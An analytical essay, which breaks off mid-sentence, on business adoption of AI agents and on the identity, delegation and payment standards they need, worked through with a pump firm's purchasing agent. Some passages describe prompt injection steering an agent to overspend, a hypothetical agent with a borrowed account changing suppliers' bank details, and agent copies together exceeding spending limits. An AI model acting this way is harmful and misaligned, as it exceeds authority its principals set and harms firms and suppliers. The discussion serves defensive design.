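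According to Gallup (2026), 16 per cent of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 53 per cent used it at least a few times a year. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the daily figure was 13 per cent in February, when Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees. These figures don't separate agents from chatbots.

The consultancy McKinsey asked about agents in an online survey in May and June 2026. The survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defined agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Of the 595 respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent in 2025. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the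 figure stayed at 22 per cent. "Scaling" means going beyond experiments and pilots, but respondents judged for themselves whether their organisation had done so.

McKinsey's percentages are probably too high for the economy as a whole. Nearly nine in ten of its respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, more than four times the Census share that spring. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, over a third of the respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American businesses are small. The survey is more useful for comparing years and types of firm than for estimating how many firms use agents.

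### Counting requests to websites

Website traffic offers a measure that doesn't depend on survey answers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. More than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) puts the automated share at 57.5 per cent.

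Non-human traffic includes search engines' crawlers, tools that check whether a site is still up, price scrapers and attacks, most of which long predate AI agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, nevertheless uses "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" to mean that non-human traffic passed 50 per cent. AI bots of every kind made only 4.2 per cent of requests for web pages in 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*, and many of those bots aren't agents. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52 per cent of requests in June 2026 were for collecting training data.

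Agent traffic is growing very fast, but the companies that measure it seldom report the level it started from. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that weekly requests from agents more than doubled over January 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *Cloudflare Reports Strong Security Demand Linked to AI Deployment*, which gives no starting number. Fortune (2026) reported in July that HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, had measured growth of 7,851 per cent in traffic from agents that act for users. But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) points out that this traffic was still a tiny percentage of the total. If agents had started at one request in 10,000, that growth would have brought them to about 0.8 per cent.

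The figures in HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) also come only from the company's customers. More than 95 per cent of the AI-driven traffic it recorded was in retail, media or travel. That may partly reflect which industries buy bot detection.

Requests are also a poor measure of how many jobs agents do. VPNCentral notes that a person shopping for a product may open a few pages, while an agent doing the same job can open hundreds or thousands. A few enthusiastic users can therefore produce a large rise in traffic.

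### How long agents work alone

AI companies can see how people use their agents, and Anthropic has published some of this data. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months.

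Users also seem to grow more trusting with practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. People may learn when they can trust the agent, or those who trust it may keep using it while the others leave.

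Anthropic thinks there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts its usage data with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. But this gap is weak evidence of an overhang, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent took. An agent that finished a job in half an hour that would take a human five hours would be using its full ability.

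Agents may well have abilities that go unused anyway, given how cautiously people treat new tools. If so, this happens in coding too, where an agent rarely needs an outsider's consent, so habit, caution or the effort of checking must explain much of it. Unused ability in purchasing or finance therefore doesn't by itself show that infrastructure is missing there.

These measurements are about a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In that analysis, it reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. This suggests that the use of coding agents is growing fast well beyond Anthropic's own staff.

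### Why software is ahead

TechRadar reports that software engineering accounts for about half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single request from an agent to another program, for example to run a test. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each account for a few per cent.

That probably overstates coding's lead, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to fix one bug while an agent buying seals may need only a handful, and because Anthropic's models are especially popular with programmers. McKinsey's respondents reported use that was much more even across functions. Overall, 12 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management (finding and organising what the firm already knows) and 10 per cent in software engineering. Manufacturing came last at 3 per cent. The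 exception was technology companies, where 31 per cent were scaling agents in software engineering.

Software still has most of the advantages a deployer could want.

| Field | How someone checks the work | How someone undoes a mistake | Outsiders who must accept the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Automatic tests, often within minutes | Restore an earlier version | Usually none |
| Purchasing | Compare the order with the request, then inspect the goods | Ask the supplier to cancel and the bank to reverse payment | Supplier and bank |
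| Finance | Compare with statements, though a bad investment can take years to show | Often difficult once money has moved | Banks and payment networks |
| Health | A clinician reviews the decision | Sometimes impossible after treatment | Hospitals, pharmacies and insurers |
| Public services | A caseworker applies the eligibility rules | Correct the record or appeal, which can take months | The government agency |

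Software has all three advantages, so we can't tell from its lead which one matters most. Missing infrastructure would produce this pattern, but so would unreliable agents, since tests catch a coding agent's errors before they do much harm. A case with only some of the advantages would be more informative.

Manufacturing ranks last for agent use in McKinsey's survey, and Bonney and colleagues find that production is among the functions where American firms that use AI are least likely to use it. A lack of shared identity or payment systems probably isn't the reason, because a factory's machines belong to the firm, and an agent that schedules them doesn't need a supplier or bank to recognise it. Mistakes in factories can spoil materials or hurt people, and much of the work is physical.

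Sourcing, which covers the pump firm's seals, is also near the bottom of the Census list. This fits the infrastructure explanation, but the figures cover all AI, including chatbots that a manager could use to compare suppliers without contacting them. That use doesn't require agent credentials. Low use of even simple AI suggests that habit, or doubts about its value, also limit adoption.

Financial firms are among the heaviest users of AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use it. Yet finance makes up only a few per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. A bank can use AI heavily to write code and read documents without letting an agent move money, so an industry's adoption rate is a poor guide to whether agents do its riskiest work.

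Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions in Anthropic's data, according to *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary by Darwin AI, which sells agents. People may be keeping agents away from such actions, but a sample dominated by coding would contain few of them in any case.

Tinkoff and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that firms put agents where they expect the most value. Retailers report using them most in marketing and sales, and manufacturers in supply chains and production. This need not conflict with the infrastructure explanation, because a missing payment system or an expensive check also lowers the value a firm can expect.

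### What firms say stops them

The best-sampled evidence on what holds firms back comes from the Census survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, an earlier study of that survey by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. The paper dates from 2024 and covers AI in general rather than agents specifically.

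There is little independent evidence on agents specifically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought participants for sessions on what impedes AI and agents in healthcare, finance and education (*CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*), but had published no findings by early December 2026. Stevie Bergman, who works on applied systems at the NIST centre running the sessions, said in May that adopters need help working out which systems suit them (GovCIO Media, *As agentic AI emerges, NIST rethinks how standards keep up*, 2026). In finance, FinRegLab (2026) concluded from a symposium it held that common standards would make disputes easier to settle and that clear regulation would give firms more confidence to adopt AI.

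In *Trust Issues Keep Firms Cautious About Agentic AI Rollouts* (2025), the trade publication PYMNTS reported a "trust gap" among executives and linked it to worries about accountability and compliance. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said that these costs had limited its use of agents. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey report, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change", a problem that McKinsey's clients pay it to solve.

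These answers are hard to use as evidence about infrastructure. A manager at the pump firm who says that agents don't apply to the business could mean that no supplier accepts orders from software, that an agent once ordered the wrong part, or that nobody has looked into it. It is also easier to choose "security" on a survey than to admit that nobody has had time to try agents.

Complaints can also rise with use. McKinsey counts 6 per cent of its respondents as high performers, meaning that they credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's profit and with significant value. In most functions, they are over three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents. They also report cost limits on coding agents about three times as often. Technology companies complain about cost roughly twice as often as retailers do. A firm can get a large bill for agents only once it runs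 them. Likewise, the pump firm won't find out that suppliers turn away its agent until it has sent the agent to some. More complaints about identity or liability could therefore be a sign that agents are spreading.

Firms are also not especially good at predicting what they will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. Firms did get better at forecasting their own adoption. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

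Surveys by vendors have further problems, because the vendor decides whom to ask, which answers to offer and whether to publish the results. A company selling identity checks may survey its own customers, who have already decided that identity is worth paying for, and give them a list of obstacles with identity near the top. The result can mislead even if everyone answers truthfully. Researchers would learn more by asking firms which agent projects they had cancelled or postponed, what each project was waiting for, and what the firm did once that was available.

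### Natural experiments

Coding agents spread without purpose-built infrastructure. They could rely instead on complements that programmers had built for one another. Programmers already kept every earlier version of their code, ran automatic tests and reviewed each other's changes before accepting them. This made an agent's work easier to check and reduced the loss from its mistakes. Coding agents therefore needed complements but didn't have to wait for them, just as cars could run on petrol from the kerosene depots.

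In McKinsey's survey, only large firms increased their use of agents in the past year. Large and small firms in the same country are subject to broadly the same liability law and can use the same open protocols, so a shortage of shared infrastructure would not by itself explain the difference. It could still be part of the explanation if large firms build private substitutes, such as their own systems for agent permissions or special agreements with suppliers.

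But large firms also have more programmers and more money to spend on reorganising work. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This resembles David and Wright's factories, where the most important complements were inside the plant. The difference doesn't prove that redesign caused the high performers' success, since profitable firms can more easily afford to redesign workflows and may be quicker to credit AI for their results.

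Website owners have deliberately put up a barrier. In mid-2025 Cloudflare began blocking, by default, crawlers that collect AI training data on all new domains. Weiss and colleagues credit such controls with creating a market in which AI companies pay for content, and count more than 50 agreements with publishers. But their count starts in 2023, so Cloudflare's change can't have led to all of them. The crawlers also kept coming, and training's share of requests from identified crawlers rose from 22 per cent in spring 2025 to 52 per cent in June 2026, though these figures may include requests that sites refused. These controls target crawlers rather than agents, but a shop could use similar ones to turn agents away.

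It is harder to find a clear example of agents taking off in some use because a missing complement arrived. Showing this would require knowing when the complement arrived and finding a similar use that went without it. Shopping is a natural place to look, because payment companies have launched tools for agents on known dates. But agents were already spreading quickly, so any rise in purchases after a launch would have to be compared with the growth of agents in general.

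Agents that read web pages have spread without a settled way to prove who sent them. They act for millions of people, but the servers they visit see an intermediary instead of the user, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The lack of proof could still hold back expensive purchases, where a supplier has far more to lose than it does by showing its prices.

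## Agent identity and delegated authority

A supplier that receives an agent's order for made-to-measure seals may want to know four things before it cuts any material:

- Which software sent the order?
- Which running copy of that software was it?
- For whom is it acting?
- What may it do on that person's or firm's behalf?

A supplier can know some of these answers without the others. It may be certain that a request comes from a well-known company's shopping agent but not know who the customer is. The identity consultant Heather Flanagan points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. People use "agent identity" for all four questions, so even with a product that gives agents identities,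 the supplier may still not know whose money will pay for the seals.

### The purchasing agent logs in

Suppose the pump firm has an account with an online parts marketplace. The quickest way to give the agent access is for the office manager to type the account's password into the agent's settings. The agent can then do everything the manager can, including changing the delivery address, and the marketplace's records will list its actions as the manager's.

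OAuth lets people avoid this. It is the standard, now nearly two decades old, behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. With OAuth, the login runs roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the marketplace's own login page, along with an identifier for the agent software and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The manager logs in on that page, so the agent never sees the password, and then approves or refuses the permissions.
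3. If the manager approves, the marketplace sends back a one-time code. The agent swaps the code for an access token, a string of characters that works for a limited time.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request. From the token, the marketplace can tell which account consented, which software asked and which permissions it has.

At this first hop, the marketplace can identify the software and the account, and it can enforce the limits it has. But OAuth permissions are often broad. The manager can typically approve "place orders" but not "buy seals for under $2,000, to arrive by Friday", so the price cap stays in the manager's instructions, where only the agent can apply it. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request permissions this specific, but it helps only if the marketplace has fields for the price and delivery date, and checks them.

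Where the cap sits matters because a prompt injection can change what an agent tries to do without changing its token. If hidden text on a supplier's page causes the agent to try to spend $5,000, the marketplace still receives a genuine token from the right software. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST, the US standards institute, about this problem. Some cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Several companies argued for at least one fixed control outside the model. A $2,000 limit that the marketplace enforces is one such control.

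The agent could instead ask the manager to approve each step. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, two NIST identity specialists warn that people who get too many such requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. A record that the manager approved an order may therefore be weak evidence that the manager knew what was in it.

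Someone could also steal the token. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares an ordinary "bearer" token to cash, because many systems will accept it from whoever holds it. Agents carry tokens through many tools, and NIST reports that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A published extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief would need the key as well. If every copy of the agent has its own key, DPoP also helps the marketplace tell one copy from another.

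### The sub-agent and the second company

The agent now creates a sub-agent to follow up on delivery times. If the agent handed over its own token, the sub-agent would have all the agent's permissions, including permission to order, and the marketplace could not tell the two apart.

Another OAuth standard, token exchange, lets the agent trade its token for a new one that the sub-agent will use. With impersonation, the new token names only the pump firm's account, so the marketplace can't tell from it that a sub-agent is involved. With delegation, it also names the sub-agent as the party acting for that account. The new token can carry narrower permissions, such as reading delivery times without placing orders, but the standard leaves that choice to the system that issues the token. A firm can therefore use token exchange and still lose track of the sub-agent or give it too much authority.

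Before issuing the new token, the marketplace needs some evidence that the program asking for it is the sub-agent. Workload identity, which identifies a running piece of software, can supply this. In SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), the system that runs the sub-agent checks what the program is and where it is running, then gives it a short-lived cryptographic credential, so nobody has to keep a long-lived password in a file. An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), is developing ways to do this across several systems. A SPIFFE credential usually names a program by its role, and identical copies often share a name unless the operator names each one separately. The credential doesn't show that the program is working for the pump firm or that it has $2,000 to spend.

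The problem is harder when the job leaves the marketplace. Suppose the sub-agent contacts a supplier's sales agent, which then books a van through a courier's system. The supplier has no reason to accept a token made for the marketplace, and a well-designed token will not work anywhere else. So the sub-agent has to log in to the supplier separately, and the supplier's agent books the van on the supplier's own account. The courier therefore doesn't know about the pump firm or its spending limit unless somebody has copied them into the booking.

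Today's methods tend to lose limits on an agent's authority at the first hop if those limits are too detailed for the available permissions to express. They lose track of the sub-agent at the second hop if the firm shares tokens or uses impersonation, and they usually lose track of the principal when the job passes through another company. WorkOS, which sells login tools to software companies, tells customers who depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth can support one party acting for another, but identity, accountability and the limits on authority can fragment when agent A delegates to agent B, which calls agent C.

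Token exchange can record such a chain by listing earlier actors inside the token. But under the standard, the receiving system should base its decision on the principal and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information only. A draft called Transaction Tokens would carry details of the original request along a chain of calls, so that agents can pass on less authority than they received. It suits systems under common control, such as one company's, better than systems run by unrelated parties.

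A chain of agents can sometimes work without passing along the principal's identity. When a human clerk books a courier, the courier rarely asks which customer the parcel is for, and each company in the chain answers to the one that hired it. If the van goes to the wrong town, the pump firm complains to the supplier, and the supplier complains to the courier. Agents can work the same way as long as every company in the chain is identifiable and keeps its records. However, this arrangement is worse at enforcing the principal's limits. If the courier's system offers a $300 rush delivery, the supplier's agent can accept it, and both agents may be unaware that the pump firm would have refused.

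An agent may also act for several principals within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If a buying service pools orders from five repair firms to get a discount, a token that names only one firm is misleading, and one that names only the buying service doesn't identify any of the five.

### Why Web Bot Auth is ahead

Many suppliers have only an ordinary website that can't issue tokens to agents. Sites have traditionally recognised bots by their internet addresses or by a label that each visitor's software sends, and anybody can fake the label. Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website, or a firm such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the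 request came from someone who holds the private key.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compares agent identity efforts using data from 19 November, and Web Bot Auth has the most downloads. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a developer's automated tests may download the same package hundreds of times and a large website may download it once. But they are better evidence than lists of companies that have announced support, which Edwards found to be a poor guide to which specifications people use.

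It leads in answering the first of the four questions. The key normally belongs to the company that runs the agent service, so every customer's agent may sign with the same key. The supplier can tell a genuine agent from an impostor, but it can't tell the pump firm's agent from a competitor's, or see whether the manager approved the purchase. Vicki Reyzelman's *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about the identity layer now forming on the web, which lets a site identify a visitor but doesn't establish whether the site should let that visitor in.

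| Method | Which software? | Which copy? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed password | Not shown | Not shown | Looks like the person who lent it | Everything that person may do |
| OAuth access token | Yes | Only with extra measures | The account that consented | Yes, often in broad terms |
| Token exchange with delegation | Yes | If each copy has its own name | Yes, where the systems accept the same tokens | Yes, and the limits can be narrower |
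| SPIFFE credential | Yes | If each copy has its own name | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, or at least who runs it | Usually not | No | No |

Web Bot Auth may have spread first because agent operators and websites can adopt it without customers doing anything and without operators disclosing who their customers are. It also lets websites tell welcome bots from unwelcome ones, which they already pay to do. That fits Chan's expectation that companies will build the controls their customers want. An operator could in principle add a separate key for each copy of the agent and a signed statement about the principal. Websites would then have to agree on what the statement means and decide whether to believe it, and there is no settled way to do either.

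### How far the standards have got

In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems out of commercial products, show how existing identity standards can work for agents. Many of their questions to industry were basic, such as what information an agent's identity needs to include and whether that identity should last for one task or permanently. They also asked how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

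The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk. This shows strong interest, though not agreement. NIST followed with the August post, which draws on those comments, and in late October with Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, described the demonstration as planned. The centre's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it a "potential" project and was inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.)

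After nine months of work, NIST had produced a summary of comments, a resource hub and two posts, but no working demonstration. This is weak evidence of how quickly companies can secure their agents, because they don't have to wait for NIST's guidance. In the August post, NIST says that firms can already use short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and work only at the intended service. For a firm's own agents on its own systems, most of the delay comes from firms being slow to adopt such measures.

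Agents from outside an organisation are less well served. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations, where managers have more control, and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. To the supplier, the pump firm's agent is one of these external agents. NIST also considers consumers' agents a harder case, since a shop has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance is working on ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage.

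The internet's standards bodies are still debating what an identifier should identify. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on the identifiers that OAuth gives to software. Flanagan reports that people have not always separated the identity of a program from the identity of one running copy. This mattered less when an app was a single service that its maker ran. It matters more when one agent product can start thousands of copies, each of which can create sub-agents. (The same meeting had a separate exploratory session on audit records.)

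In September, the OAuth group discussed a proposal to bind tokens to keys with standard web signatures, the same kind that Web Bot Auth uses. If it succeeds, one signing method might help prove both which software is making a request and that the token belongs to it. That is still some way off, and Flanagan cautions that the group's proposals are at different stages and that discussing one does not make it a standard.

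Edwards goes further, calling identity and delegation the "least settled" layers of agent technology. Developers have largely converged on MCP and A2A for tool access and communication, while many approaches to identity compete without a clear winner. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, published this as a guest post on its blog in December, so the conclusion is Edwards's own. Edwards runs two companies that work on this problem, Authrty and cheqd, and belongs to one of the foundation's working groups. A company with an identity product to sell benefits if no approach has won yet. But Edwards also reports that the most-used effort does not use the technologies the foundation promotes, which is a less convenient finding for someone with these ties.

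The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that the identity layer was "still maturing in its use and deployment". Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Both agree with NIST that the pieces for a simple login exist and that the difficulty is connecting them between organisations, though people who work on identity might be expected to find it unfinished.

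### Number plates for agents

A registry could help where OAuth doesn't preserve the identity of the principal. The August 2026 workshop behind the article by Hadfield and colleagues produced a fairly detailed design for one. The pump firm would register its agent with an independent registry, which would record the firm as the legal person responsible. The agent would get a pseudonymous identifier to show suppliers. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little to a stranger, but someone with a good enough reason could ask the registry to trace it.

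The registry could also hold an "agent profile" listing the agent's models and other components, its principal, what it may do and who authorised it, and perhaps its goals. A supplier could choose how much to check. It might ignore identity for a $20 box of standard washers, confirm that an identifier exists for a larger order, and ask to see the agent's authority to buy for $2,000 of made-to-measure seals. As in Chan and colleagues' scheme, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive details until a legal process required their release.

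Hadfield and colleagues call the identifiers "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same user. The number plate comparison is misleading here, since every camera records the same plate. With pairwise identifiers, a supplier and a courier could not match their records to find out that they had dealt with the same agent. Only the registry could connect the records. This protects the agent's user, but it also makes an investigation depend on the registry keeping good records and answering promptly.

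#### Copies and mergers

Unlike a car, an agent can split into many. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system must handle agents that people copy, split or merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and should track each agent's ancestry and authority. They do not explain how the registry would do this.

When an agent copies itself, it is harder to enforce spending limits than to trace who is responsible. Suppose the pump firm's agent makes twenty copies, all using the same registration, to approach twenty suppliers. Anyone harmed by a copy can still trace it to the firm. But if each copy can spend $2,000, the firm could end up with $40,000 of seals even though every supplier sees an order within the limit. The registry could give each copy its own identifier and divide the $2,000 among them, or a central system could keep a running total. Either would have to work as fast as agents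 can copy themselves. A bank or card company that sees all the payments may be better placed to keep that total than an identity registry.

Mergers are harder because they can combine agents that act for different principals. Suppose the pump firm and a neighbouring garage merge their purchasing agents. If the new agent inherits both firms' permissions, it could spend the garage's money on pump seals. If it keeps only the permissions both agents had, it may be unable to do either job. The simplest solution is to treat the merged agent as new and have both firms authorise it again. This keeps responsibility clear but loses some of the speed that made merging attractive.

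#### Operators who stay out

A fraudster has no reason to register honestly, but the registry can still help if banks, computing providers and other important services refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or makes biological materials. These checks can be useful even if they don't identify the fraudster, because they block the most profitable kinds of fraud. This reduces *s* in the deployer's rule, which is what the fraudster gains from using an agent.

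Registration works only if a service can tell that it is dealing with an agent, and an unregistered agent with a borrowed password can look like a person. A bank might respond by asking everybody to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this burden for people. An AI with no principal could not register honestly, but like a fraudster, it could use a stolen login or a registration in the name of a shell company.

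The quality of registries could also vary. The proposal relies on third parties and voluntary adoption, and a registry that earns a fee for each registration has some incentive to check applicants less carefully. Suppliers would then need to know which registries to trust. Browser makers face a similar problem with the companies that vouch for websites, and they remove those that do the job badly. No one has an equivalent power over agent registries yet. Even a registry that misses some criminals would still be useful, because most disputes over seals will involve real businesses that made a mistake, and an honest registration would make the responsible firm much easier to find.

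#### What the identifiers reveal

Flanagan worries about the privacy of people who use agents. Someone might use an agent to manage an illness, find affordable housing, or look for work without their employer finding out. Tracking companies already infer a lot about people from the websites they visit. An agent's requests could reveal more, because they may include what the person wants, under what constraints, and which decisions the person is willing to leave to software. Flanagan's example is a request for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets the traveller to a secret job interview.

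Pairwise identifiers answer part of this objection, since an airline and a clinic could not link a traveller's visits by comparing identifiers. They could still link the visits by email address, payment card or home address. The registry is a more serious risk. If services query it whenever an agent contacts them, it could build up a list of every service that agent has contacted, even without recording what the transactions contain. Hadfield and colleagues recognise the danger of central registries and recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules on who may use it.

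A better technical solution would be a signed credential that the agent carries and a supplier can check without contacting the registry. The credential might show only that a registered business has authorised purchases of up to $2,000. This would fit Flanagan's point that checking authority does not always require a name. But skipping the registry makes cancellation harder, because the supplier may not learn that the firm withdrew the authority an hour ago. Short-lived credentials reduce that risk but must be renewed more often.

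The sharpest conflict is over the agent's purpose, which Hadfield and colleagues include as an optional part of its profile. A laboratory supplier has a strong reason to ask why an agent wants biological materials. An airline has much less need to know why somebody is flying, and might use the answer to charge more. Making purpose optional allows for both cases, but it also lets each counterparty decide how much to ask for. A person with few alternatives may have to disclose whatever the seller wants. The pump firm has less to fear, since the supplier needs its name and address for the invoice anyway. This is a reason to start with businesses, and with the few purchases where a mistake would be dangerous.

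### What happens without proper identity

Organisations do deploy agents without purpose-built identity tools. NIST says that giving personal and work credentials to agents has "quickly become a common pattern". It also describes firms that run agents on employees' own computers with the employees' full access, particularly for software development. The O'Reilly article also claims that most deployments use no purpose-built identity tools. None of this gives a reliable percentage. NIST relied on public comments and conversations with industry, and people who sell identity products probably wrote many of the comments. But NIST had no product to sell, and the practice is easy to explain, because a password already works on almost every system and the other side doesn't have to change anything.

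The lack of agent identity therefore doesn't block most current uses, but it could still block some transactions. NIST singles out payments and the sharing of health information, where organisations need to be able to prove afterwards who did what. If a supplier refuses orders over $10,000 unless it can verify who authorised them, an honest agent can't place one with a borrowed password. There is no good count of how many suppliers do this. Only a small share of agent activity is in finance, which could be because agents lack identity, but unreliable agents and the difficulty of undoing payments would produce the same pattern.

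John Bradshaw's *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reuses an existing service account, a login made for software rather than a person, with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these alone shows clearly what happened. The example illustrates how reusing a convenient login can both cause damage and make it hard to explain, though it can't show how often this happens.

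Borrowed logins cause three problems for the pump firm. If the manager and two agents use the same password, the marketplace's log shows only one user. The firm may be able to tell from its own records who placed an order, but the supplier usually can't see those records. The login also doesn't show the $2,000 limit, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the agent broke its instructions or followed bad ones. And the firm can't shut out one agent without changing the password for everybody, so a busy manager has a reason to leave a misbehaving agent connected until the end of the day.

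The confusion can hurt the firm, which may have to pay for an order that nobody there wanted because the record shows the manager placing it. It can also hurt the supplier, who will struggle to prove otherwise if the manager personally places a bad order and blames the agent. If that happens often enough to leave suppliers with more than a quarter of the losses, the firm in the earlier example would profit from an agent that costs society more than it saves. Proper identification would end that profit, so such a firm has little reason to adopt it quickly.

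Most firms that share passwords are probably taking the easiest route. NIST expects them to continue until the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way. The OpenID Foundation warned in its comments to NIST that teams will cut corners if security is too burdensome. The marketplace may have the most power to change this. It could offer agents a quick consent screen with a spending limit and refuse password logins from software, but to enforce the refusal it would have to recognise when software was typing the password.

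## Payments made by agents

Once the pump firm's agent has chosen the seals, it has to pay for them. The office manager could give it the company card number, which works on almost any website. But banks and shops designed card payment for a person who looks at a total and clicks "buy".

### Why cards fit agents badly

In an online card payment, the shop sends the card details and the amount to a payment processor. The processor passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which accepts or refuses the payment within seconds. Fraud systems along the way check for signs of a bot, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers. An agent making a legitimate purchase can show many of the same signs. Angie Jones of the AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, describes a friend who asks an agent to buy groceries and school supplies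 but has to step in because websites block bots.

Consent is the other difficulty. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, points out that an agent's user may consent before the purchase, which may then happen through an interface the user never sees. If the manager approves "seals for under $2,000" on Monday and the agent buys them on Wednesday, the issuer sees only a payment to a seal supplier. Shops, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

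Payment companies already sell a partial fix. With Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, the agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. If the customer approves, Link returns a single-use credential, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. The agent never sees the real card number, so a hijacked agent can't keep spending elsewhere. But if the customer has to approve every purchase, the agent can't buy anything when the customer is unavailable.

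### One purchase through AP2

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly to let agents buy things while their users are away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check every approval. A prompt injection that manipulates the agent therefore shouldn't compromise the checks.

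AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may spend and from which card or account. Either can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves one particular order. If the manager goes home after giving the agent its task, the purchase runs like this:

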